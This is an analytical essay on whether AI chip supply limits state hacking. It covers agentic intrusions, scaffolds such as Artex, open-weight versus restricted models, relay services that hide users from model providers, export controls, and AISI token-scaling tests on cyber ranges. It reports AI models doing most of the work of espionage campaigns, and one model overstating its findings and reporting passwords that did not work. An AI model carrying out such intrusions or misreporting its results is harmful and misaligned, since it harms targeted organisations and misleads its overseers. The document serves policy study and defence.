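# Computing Power as a Limit on State Hacking with AI: National Capacity, Restricted Models and Intermediaries

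## How states use AI in cyber operations and where the computing happens

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into other people's computers that a government carries out or pays someone else to carry out. For decades, governments ran these operations with human hackers and fairly ordinary machines. Since 2025, some have handed much of the work to AI models, which need large numbers of specialised chips. Most of those chips are in the United States and China, which together have about ninety per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run the most capable systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Other governments that want AI for their hackers have to build their own computing capacity, borrow someone else's, or steal it.

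The purposes of state cyber operations include espionage, placing access in advance and disruption. In espionage, states copy information out of a network. Vapor Panda, a group that the security firm CrowdStrike links to China, targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries over 11 days in October 2026, according to Sabin's *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (2026). Placing access in advance means breaking into a system, such as a water utility's, and leaving it undisturbed so that the access is available in a crisis. American intelligence agencies described a Chinese campaign of this kind, Volt Typhoon, in their 2025 threat assessment, MeriTalk reported. Disruption is the purpose outsiders notice. In early November 2026, somebody raised the temperature in the refrigeration systems of dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. Suspicion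 fell on Russia, and some suspected Iran, but Sabin found no clear evidence that AI was involved.

The remaining purpose is money, for which North Korea stands out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in 2024 that North Korea's hackers work to raise revenue despite sanctions, as well as to collect intelligence. In late October 2026 they stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance.

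States that use AI still hack for the same four purposes. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

### The stages of an operation

Cyber operations follow roughly the same order whatever their purpose. The attackers begin with reconnaissance, studying the target's staff, suppliers and internet-facing software. They look for a weakness, which may be a flaw in a program or a person they can fool, and use it to get in. Once inside, they collect passwords and keys and use them to move from the first machine to the ones that matter, which practitioners call lateral movement. They hide their presence and set up a second way in, in case someone closes the first. Then spies copy data out and sort it, thieves move the money, saboteurs cause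 damage, and groups that want access for later use wait. The attackers also do preparatory work that never touches the target, such as writing malware and setting up servers.

Attackers now use AI for some of the work at every stage of a cyber operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, is a useful catalogue because Google sees both the misuse of its own Gemini models and the break-ins that its staff investigate. For reconnaissance, attackers asked models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies, which helps them choose whom to send forged emails. To find weaknesses, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts, working through known software flaws and checking which attack code worked. Russian-linked malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations included filler code written by a model to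 make the malware look harmless. One program contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers also use AI in later stages, to spread through networks and analyse what they have stolen.

Until 2025, states used AI in cyber operations almost entirely as an assistant, with people asking it for help and acting on the answers themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski date the change to that year's espionage campaign by a Chinese state group, in which Anthropic's Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. An AI system that works this way, choosing and running tools in a loop until it reaches a goal, is called an agent.

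The new tools are fast, but their users trade away stealth and depth, according to Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber firm Twenty and is quoted in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right, the tools suit a broad search for secrets better than the long, undetected access that a campaign like Volt Typhoon depends on. The attacks are also not new in kind. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributed the danger to old flaws that hackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. When he said this in November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

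### Training, inference and tokens

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips designed for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. A model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means finding those numbers, and inference means running the finished model to do a job. A hacking operation directly uses compute only for inference.

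Developers count and price inference in tokens, pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. Planning alone took roughly 1.4 billion input tokens, or about a billion words, in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, according to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). Agents use so many tokens partly because the model reprocesses the same notes and tool outputs at each step.

Training a leading model takes one large cluster of accelerators for months because it consists of a very long sequence of steps, each starting from the parameters produced by the last. At each step, every accelerator runs a share of the training text through the model and calculates how the parameters should change to improve the predictions. The accelerators must then pool their results before the next step can start. Chips that wait for one another this often need extremely fast links, so developers put them on one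 site, or on a few sites connected by dedicated fibre.

Some arithmetic gives the size. A US rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, drew its line for the most advanced models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. So:

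10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 8,000 years on one chip.

Thirty thousand such chips, working together, need a little over three months. Three hundred need 26 years.

Inference has no such bottleneck, because each conversation with a model is independent of the others and copies in different countries need no link. Each copy needs enough accelerators to hold the model's weights in memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of roughly ten large accelerators. A state can therefore spread its inference over many small sites and use older chips. In *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay on national compute strategies, Leicht names Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, as good enough for general inference. He also warns that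 a country cannot stockpile tokens the way it stores gas for the winter. If it loses its chips or its access, the work stops at once.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, such as the leading versions of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Their developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. A frontier model is restricted if its developer or the developer's government bars some countries or users from using it. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, publishes the weights, so anyone with enough accelerators can run the model.

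Neither sort of model breaks into a network unaided. It needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to divide work among several agents. A Chinese engineer released one such scaffold, Artex, for cyberdefence in the summer of 2026, and hackers adapted it. Constantin, citing the FBI, reports that Artex contains no model and relies on outside ones. Vapor Panda connected it to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and to a commercial model. The engineer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate. A scaffold runs on an ordinary computer and is free to copy, but the computing power needed to run the model is scarce.

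Sovereign compute is compute that a state controls in law and in practice, so that no foreign government or company can cut it off. A data centre on national soil does not qualify if an American cloud company runs it and the US government can order the company to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers can achieve control over inference but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders. Leicht notes that even control over inference is a matter of degree, since a country that runs all its own inference must still keep importing new chips and models.

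### Four ways to obtain AI for an operation

To use AI in a cyber operation, a state can train a model and run it on its own chips. It can run an open-weight model on chips it owns, rents or steals. It can use a foreign company's model over the internet, either openly or through an intermediary, meaning anyone between the state and the model or compute it uses. It can also steal model weights that a developer never published. For anyone trying to detect or prevent the operation, these options differ mainly in who else can see it and who can shut it off.

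| Source of the AI | Who can see the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, own chips | The state alone | No outsider directly; chip exporters can limit growth |
| Open-weight model, own chips | The state alone | No outsider directly; chip exporters can limit growth |
| Open-weight model, rented chips | The cloud company sees the account and the load, seldom the content | The cloud company or its government |
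| Open-weight model, stolen computing | The owner, on noticing | The owner or its cloud company |
| Foreign model, used openly | The provider, including every prompt | The provider or its government |
| Foreign model, through an intermediary | The provider sees the prompts; the intermediary also sees who pays | The provider, the intermediary, or either one's government |
| Stolen weights | Whoever hosts the chips, if not the state itself | Whoever controls the chips; the developer cannot |

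Training its own model gives a state the most privacy but is by far the most expensive option. Leicht observed in 2025 that every ambitious attempt to catch up with the leading developers, except perhaps xAI's, had failed despite heavy spending. A state may still train a narrower model. Leicht thinks the most likely reason is military and security use, where a government wants outsiders to know as little as possible about how its system makes decisions.

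A state that uses an open-weight model doesn't have to pay to train one, and nobody can recall the model after publication. What outsiders can still see depends on whose chips run it. A company that rents out accelerators knows who holds the account, how that customer pays and how heavily the chips are used. It does not normally read what customers compute, so a hacking agent and a customer-service bot can look much alike to it. Stealing computing power is riskier than renting it, because the victim gets the bill. SecurityBrief described one intrusion, from Google's research, in which someone broke into a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services, started up machines and requested a larger allowance of graphics chips. That description does not link the intrusion to a state, but a state could use the same method.

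Open weights do not guarantee privacy. DeepSeek publishes its models and also sells access to them on its own servers. A group that uses those servers leaves its prompts with DeepSeek, as it would with a closed provider.

When a state uses a foreign company's model, the computing happens in the provider's data centres, even if the attack is elsewhere. The Android malware PROMPTSPY shows how this works, regardless of who wrote it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it sent a description of the victim's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which returned the taps and swipes to perform. Google then disabled the assets behind the malware. Likewise, Anthropic could find and stop the 2025 Claude campaign only because the hackers had chosen a proprietary model, according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, which predicts that attackers will move to open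 models for that reason.

Governments can also cut off access to models, if clumsily. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July.

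Stolen weights would give a thief with the chips to run them the quality of a frontier model and the privacy of an open one. Google (2026) said in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, long-running groups that usually work for states. It had, however, seen frequent attempts by private firms at model extraction, which means querying a model in bulk to copy its abilities. Training another model on the answers is called distillation, and it produces an imitation without taking the original weights. The lack of observed attacks is only mildly reassuring. In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI lack defences against China's hackers, according to Constantin.

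### Three meanings of "proxy"

Writers on cyber security use the word "proxy" for a private firm that hacks on a ministry's behalf, for a reseller that sells the firm access to an AI model, and for the string of other people's home routers through which the firm reaches its target. These proxies hide different things from different people.

Private hacking firms obscure a government's role in cyber operations. According to Just Security, China has many hacking groups that work essentially as businesses, breaking into many organisations and then selling what they find to state and commercial customers. A ministry that buys from them may never have ordered the intrusion, and the computing power behind it may be on the contractor's account.

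A reseller hides its customer from the provider of a restricted model by forwarding the customer's requests through accounts held elsewhere. The provider sees the prompts arrive from a customer it has accepted. In China such a service is called a "transfer station", or relay.

The routers carry the attacker's traffic and hide its origin from the victim, but they have no bearing on who supplies the AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught the Chinese group APT27 using Gemini to help write software for managing what was probably a network of such routers. The program passed traffic through three machines in a row, where an ordinary VPN uses one. Its supported devices included home routers and mobile Wi-Fi units, whose addresses look like those of private households.

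## Three views on whether computing power limits state hacking

Analysts disagree about whether the scarcity of AI chips holds state hackers back. Some think it does, and that denying a rival chips therefore also denies it cyber power. Others think the serious hacking states already have enough compute, and that their success depends on people, a supply of software flaws and their tolerance for being noticed. A third group accepts that chips matter but expects restrictions to push the excluded states into building or finding replacements.

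Much of the argument concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most writers on the subject focus on China, the only rival of the United States with a realistic prospect of building a similar model, so their conclusions apply only partly to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

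### Compute is a real limit

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that the number of intrusions a government could run used to depend on how many skilled people it had, because they needed days or weeks to find a flaw, write an exploit for it and work their way through a network. Models now do a good deal of that work, and as the shortage of experts eases, compute becomes the scarce resource. A state can use compute to train a better model or to run an existing one for longer. On the second use, IAPS relies on British government tests in which models got further through a simulated attack when they had more tokens.

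The argument specific to states concerns zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. Governments have long found or bought zero-days and kept them for valuable targets, but these stocks lose value if everyone's AI is finding the same flaws. IAPS thinks a state with plenty of compute could get round this by training specialised systems to find flaws on demand in whatever software a chosen target runs. It could also keep agents probing a well-defended network until they found a way in. Both uses consume inference compute for as long as they last, so a state short of compute would have to ration them.

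IAPS concludes that American export controls on chips deny rivals cyber capability and that the US government should enforce them better. It suggests checks on where exported chips are, auditors for the export trade, know-your-customer checks at cloud companies and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment sales.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added two points when he interviewed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on 15 April 2026, though he said he was undecided and playing devil's advocate. The first was that American developers reach a dangerous level of capability first because they have more compute, which gives American companies time to repair their software before anyone hostile has an equivalent model. The second was that even a state that trains such a model may be unable to run many copies of it, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand.

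Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, disputes the common objection that clever programming can make up for missing chips. It argues that developers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so developers with more compute tend to discover more of them. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as models take over more of the research. It thinks American developers might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the remaining loopholes. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrain, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion as well as a security one.

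The weakest step in the argument is from a country's total compute to the compute available to its hackers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly argues that national totals are misleading for training, because China only has to concentrate enough accelerators for one laboratory to match the Americans. A hacking unit needs far less compute than a laboratory, and in an authoritarian state it can presumably get priority. A country could therefore have far less compute than the United States and still never turn down an operation for lack of chips.

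IAPS also reports facts that fit poorly with its conclusion. Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's smallest model of 2024, completed attacks on simulated networks when researchers built a suitable scaffold around it, and it outperformed larger models that had no scaffold, including the later Claude Sonnet 4. Rivals can still rent compute from cloud companies. In April, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, which implied a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. That lead helps only if defenders use the time, and in one survey that IAPS cites, just 15 per cent of organisations with industrial control systems installed patches monthly or more often.

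Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese developers smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling American models. That may well be right, but it makes the claim hard to test. The controls have clearly reduced the number of good chips in China. Judging how far they have held back Chinese models, let alone Chinese hackers, would require a comparison with a world without loopholes, which nobody has observed.

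### The limit lies elsewhere

Huang told Patel that China reached the level of compute needed for a model like Mythos some time ago. He said Mythos "was trained on fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China has plenty of that sort of capacity. Denial as Patel described it would work only if China had no compute at all. Since China has some, the outcome depends on how much the task requires.

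Huang argued that a country can make up for a shortage of one input with another. Chinese factories cannot get the machines that make the most advanced chips, but he said the older chips they make are roughly equal to Hopper, the Nvidia generation on which he said developers trained most of today's models. China can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, which wastes electricity, but China has plenty. He considered algorithms even more important, estimating that better chip manufacturing brings a yearly gain of about 25 per cent while good computer science could bring a tenfold improvement, and he said China has half the world's AI researchers. He concluded that the United States should talk to China about what neither side ought to use AI for, and continue selling it chips so that developers everywhere keep building on American hardware.

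Nvidia makes its money by selling those chips, and Huang complained in the same conversation that American policy was making it lose a vast part of the world market. He gave no figures for Mythos's training. Big Technology pointed out that Anthropic built the model outside Nvidia's ecosystem, so it isn't clear how much he knows about it.

Huang's evidence on energy also weakens his argument. He described Chinese data centres standing completely empty with the power on, which means China is short of chips to put in them. Patel similarly argued that, because China has so much spare electricity, every chip the United States sells it becomes additional Chinese compute. Huang answered that America was ahead and should stay ahead, with a hundred times more compute than anywhere else. That answer is compatible with China having enough compute to train one Mythos, but it does not address Patel's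 worry about a million copies. Huang's only reply to that worry was that China has plenty of compute.

A better argument for looking beyond compute is what China achieved before its hackers had AI agents. In *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* (CSIS, May 2026), Nikita Shah describes how the group Salt Typhoon got so far into American telephone networks that two years later the United States could not say with confidence that it had gone. People had to break in first, though Shah suspects that the group then used language models to pick out individuals, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, from the mass of data it had reached.

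China has a great many such people. Shah traces hundreds of thousands of them through hacking competitions, universities, practice ranges and militia units into the Ministry of State Security and the army. China also has an organised supply of software flaws. Private companies search for them, and the law requires the companies to report what they find to the state. Officials then either tell the developer, who can repair the flaw, or keep it for offensive operations, according to IAPS. The government thus gets zero-days without having to find them all itself. Because the searchers are spread over many firms, Shah thinks the system can rebuild itself faster than the United States can disrupt it.

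None of this requires an accelerator. The pipeline would also benefit from AI regardless of who owned the chips, since private researchers who find more flaws with a model's help have more to hand over. But it collects only the flaws researchers happen to find in the software they happen to study. IAPS worries about flaws found on demand, and it isn't obvious that any number of competition winners could provide those. The argument also doesn't extend well to smaller states, which lack both the accelerators and the hundreds of thousands of recruits.

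Shah goes further and mentions suggestions that China built its own version of Mythos a few years ago that was more autonomous and easier to scale. If that were true, compute would not have been an obstacle, but she offers no evidence for it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, thought it "quite possible" that China has very good models it has not shown, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A government with such a tool would be unlikely to reveal it, so China's silence proves little, but the possibility alone cannot support a conclusion.

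A state's tolerance for error may also limit its hacking with AI. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) bases this argument on the 2025 hacking campaign that used Claude. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude overstated its findings, and sometimes it reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. A group that hacks widely for trade secrets can tolerate such errors because it has many other targets, but an agency trying to reach one closely guarded person may alert the target with a single clumsy attempt. Uren therefore expected China and North Korea to adopt automated hacking sooner than Western agencies, at least in the short term, regardless of which chips each side had.

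Vapor Panda's fast, sprawling campaign of October 2026 fits Uren's prediction well, but it is a weaker argument that compute doesn't matter. Broad, careless hacking uses more inference than narrow, careful hacking because every failed attempt uses inference too. The states Uren expected to take up AI hacking first will also want the most compute for it.

Uren identified building the scaffold as another constraint in the same campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said this was the hardest part and the part that took human effort. He estimated that once the scaffold existed, one person could do what had taken a team of about ten.

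Research on scaffolds, the software built around a model, partly supports him. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. They had a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware, look for nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. They added handmade components, including filters that search code for suspicious patterns, a collection of exploits, and a tool that runs the program to confirm that an attack disrupts its memory. The complete system found all nine. Without the handmade components, the same model found none that the tool could confirm, although it cited the right line of code for two. Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model and scaffold together, and that restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient.

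The result is a weak argument for using small models, because this one added very little and people who knew what sort of flaw to look for did the rest. It is still encouraging for a state with many skilled hackers and a familiar kind of target. We can't learn much from it about obscure flaws in software that experts have been checking for decades, which is where Mythos caused alarm.

Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a system that redesigns scaffolds automatically. On a test of 89 command-line tasks, the same model completed between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow then used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. This took 192 accelerators running for seven days, or about 32,000 accelerator-hours. A good scaffold therefore made an open-weight model dangerous, but only with a fair amount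 of compute, which even a small government could afford if it could find a seller.

The amount of compute an attacker needs may rise, although everyone on this side of the argument assumes it will stay roughly the same. If defenders use each new model to find and fix flaws, an attacker with last year's model has fewer left to discover, and the compute that was sufficient in April is no longer sufficient by December. How quickly that happens depends on the defenders, and the survey of industrial operators suggests that many of them will be slow.

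### Restriction produces alternatives

The theory behind the remaining view comes from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that global networks tend to concentrate power. Many liberal scholars had expected globalisation to spread it, because countries that depend on one another have less reason for coercion. Businesses looking for efficiency route their dealings through a few hubs. Newcomers join the hub that others already use, which makes it more useful still, and a competitor has to persuade many users to move at once. A state with authority over the hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

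To have these powers, a state needs more than favorable geography. It needs legal or physical control of the hub, and domestic laws and institutions that allow it to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman's two main cases differ in these respects. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between about 11,000 financial institutions, and the United States and its allies together could both read these messages and expel a country's banks. The United States could collect information over the internet without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from the network.

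Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hubs are now a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them. American providers can see a foreign user's prompts, and with the directive of June 2026 Washington showed that it could also close the chokepoint. COCOM, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, controlled machines and blueprints, whereas the directive controlled access to a running service, which a government can withdraw within days. Woodward and Rogoyski expect users to respond to coercion by leaving, as the theory predicts, and to leave faster if it is repeated.

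Farrell and Newman are more cautious about exit than that line suggests. They argue that established networks resist change in the short to medium term, and that individual users who want to leave are locked in. But AI is a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, whereas a hacking unit gains nothing from other people's use of its model. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network from their argument, and an open-weight model running on a state's own chips comes close to that description. Accelerator chips fall somewhere between. Few companies can make good ones, but a chip normally keeps working after delivery whether or not the seller's government approves. Leaving an American model should therefore be easier than leaving the dollar payment system or doing without American chips.

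The two effects also conflict. A government that cuts hackers off from its country's models loses the visibility into their activity that exposed the 2025 Claude campaign, and may not learn what they use next.

One of the two precedents Woodward and Rogoyski offer is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to stop adversaries from communicating in secret. The knowledge still spread through academic papers and open-source software, and industry objected. By 2000 the government had dismantled most of the rules. The usual lesson is that export controls work badly on anything people can copy for almost nothing. This applies fully to model weights and scaffolds, but not to accelerators. An encryption program of the 1990s ran on an ordinary office computer, while a large open-weight model needs a rack of specialised chips, which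 nobody can download.

The other precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance of continued access is ever fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI, because the models belong to private companies that also have duties to shareholders and creditors.

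GPS is a good precedent for why a state would build its own alternative, but a weaker guide to how long that would take. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, and BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020. Rivals to GPS also had a fixed target, because a receiver only has to calculate its position. A state copying this year's frontier model will find that the frontier has moved by the time it finishes. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that restriction causes delay. Even if it fails in the end, they write, "it fails slowly", and a state locked out for months or years suffers in the meantime. They mean this as a warning to America's allies, but it applies equally to America's adversaries, and delaying those adversaries is close to what IAPS and Patel hope for.

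In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Charles Sun (2026), a China analyst at Yale, argues that the replacements appear because export controls feed a loop. The controls reduce the supply of foreign chips, so Chinese companies rely more on domestic compute. Local governments subsidise it and pay more to firms that choose Chinese hardware. One development zone in Beijing, for example, refunds 40 per cent of computing costs on domestic AI chips and 30 per cent on others. Companies then build their engineering around the subsidised machines and would find it expensive to switch, so their interests align with the state's priorities. To reach the performance that earns further support, they acquire capability wherever they can, including by distilling American models. Americans then demand tighter controls, and the loop begins again.

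Sun gives the example of Manus, which tried to leave China by moving its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and agreeing to a $2 billion sale to Meta. China imposed exit bans on Manus's co-founders and in April 2026 ordered the parties to withdraw the deal. Sun writes about commercial AI, so the connection with hacking is indirect. Firms that depend this heavily on the state are in no position to refuse a security service that asks for their models or data centres.

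The loop explains motive, but a highly motivated company can still lack chips. Sun acknowledges that the loop holds only while domestic compute is good enough to produce competitive models. If the gap with foreign chips became too wide, he says, dependence on Chinese hardware would lead to failure. In May 2026 he judged that China had not reached that point. He also grants that controls have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers of capability and preserved part of the American lead.

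It is also doubtful that the controls caused much of China's effort. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national semiconductor fund years before the first large round of restrictions in October 2022. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, China will build its own industry whether or not the United States allows chip sales. Selling could even speed the spread of Chinese hardware. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that Nvidia chips in Chinese laboratories would free Huawei's scarce ones for export to other countries. These points are a problem for Sun, whose loop needs the controls to make a difference, and for Huang, who wants to sell chips to keep the world on American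 technology.

Governments can accept this view and still keep restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) holds that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined chips as a chokepoint, and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It proposes more points of control, so that a state would have to evade all of them at once. The additions would be limits on who may run what queries on a model, and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud.

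### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is factual, and the most basic question is how much computing power an operation needs. If a competent intrusion takes a modest, fixed amount of inference, Huang is right that there is a threshold, and compute beyond it adds little. If results keep improving as the attacker uses more compute, there is no threshold, and IAPS is right that a richer state can always attempt something a poorer one cannot. The answer may differ by type of work. More compute could soon stop helping a search for default passwords and unpatched servers, but it might keep helping a search for unknown flaws in a hardened system for a long time.

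A country's total computing power is only a rough guide to how much its hackers can use. They compete for accelerators with banks, laboratories and chatbot services, so their access depends on what share the government can claim and how fast. Few people doubt that China can run capable models, but there is disagreement about how many copies it can run at once and whether its intelligence services ever have to wait for computing power. For North Korea, the more basic question is whether it has enough suitable chips of its own to run a good model at all.

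A domestic shortage of computing power may not limit a state's hacking if good substitutes exist. Anthropic and IAPS treat smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation as loopholes that better enforcement would close, while Sun and Chatham House treat evasion as an expected result of restrictions. The two sides disagree partly about how enforcement will develop, which no one can measure yet. Researchers can measure some of what a hacker gives up by using a substitute, such as the capability lost by settling for an open-weight model.

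Even a restriction that limits attackers might do more harm than good, because defenders need the same models and are more likely to obey the rules. Woodward and Rogoyski fear that a country without its own developers could lose access to the best models for defence while its enemies attack it with models nearly as good. IAPS wants the United States to keep its advantage and use it to fix software before rivals catch up. Both positions depend on how soon an excluded attacker finds a replacement, and on whether its target, such as a hospital or water company, has installed the fixes by then.

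## How much computing power an AI-run cyber operation needs

IAPS relied on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models for the British government. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model attack them without human help. It caps the number of tokens the model may read and write in each attempt. This cap, or token budget, lets AISI measure how far an attack gets with a given amount of inference, and the number of tokens can then be converted into a number of chips.

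The Last Ones is the range AISI has published most about. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though an earlier paper estimated 14. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

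### What extra tokens buy

That earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the start of that period, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from the end. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no extra skill to get this improvement, only the money to run the model for longer.

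The 59 per cent looks like a relative gain. Multiplying 9.8 by 1.59 gives about 16, which is the average that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports for Opus 4.6 on 100 million tokens. Progress was log-linear, meaning that multiplying the budget by a given factor adds the same number of steps wherever one starts:

steps ≈ a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(tokens)

For Opus 4.6, b is about 6, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about six steps. The last two rows below extrapolate beyond what AISI tested. The costs are based on AISI's figure of roughly $85 for an attempt using 100 million tokens.

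| Tokens per attempt | Average steps, Opus 4.6 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | $8.50 |
| 100 million | 16 | $85 |
| 1 billion | 22, if the line continues | $850 |
| 10 billion | 28, if the line continues | $8,500 |

The line must end by step 32, the last step of the attack, and a model may get stuck well before that. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

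A better model completes more of an attack with the same number of tokens. Mythos Preview, two months newer than Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps on 100 million tokens and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to reach the same average, assuming it keeps improving with more tokens. But IAPS estimates that Mythos costs roughly five times as much per token, so averaging 22 steps would cost about $425 with Mythos and $850 with Opus 4.6. On these estimates, a state without the newest model could match that average for about twice the money.

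AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security-testing company Irregular, explains that many older models soon stopped improving when given more compute, because they lost track of what they had tried and could not recover from failures. Models released from November 2025 could make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. Extra compute therefore helps most when a state already has a good model, and can only partly make up for lacking one.

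The gains from new models have continued. In May 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The model also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The best models in the earlier paper had averaged no more than 1.4 of that range's seven steps.

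Log-linear scaling also affects which targets a state has enough computing power to hack. AISI gives the example of a model that completes 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might complete 30 per cent with 50 million. Suppose that real targets behaved like those tasks and that a state had a trillion tokens. It would get into 25,000 targets if it used 2 million tokens on each of 500,000, but only 6,000 if it used 50 million on each of 20,000. Short attempts are enough for the easy targets, and long ones use most of their tokens on the hard ones. A group that will take any company's secrets therefore gets far more from each token than an agency that needs to get into one particular ministry.

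Long attempts also become wasteful after a point. AISI and Irregular tracked the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost fell at first as the token budget grew and then rose, because the extra tokens went into runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it could not solve.

On a real network, repeated attempts also make the operator easier to detect, and defenders who notice one attempt can stop the next. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model could keep trying things until something worked. The curves therefore probably overstate how much extra compute helps against a closely monitored target. Nobody has published an equivalent curve for a network with people defending it.

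### The December 2026 result

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders planted a way into earlier ranges but not this one, which also has stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every run they completed.

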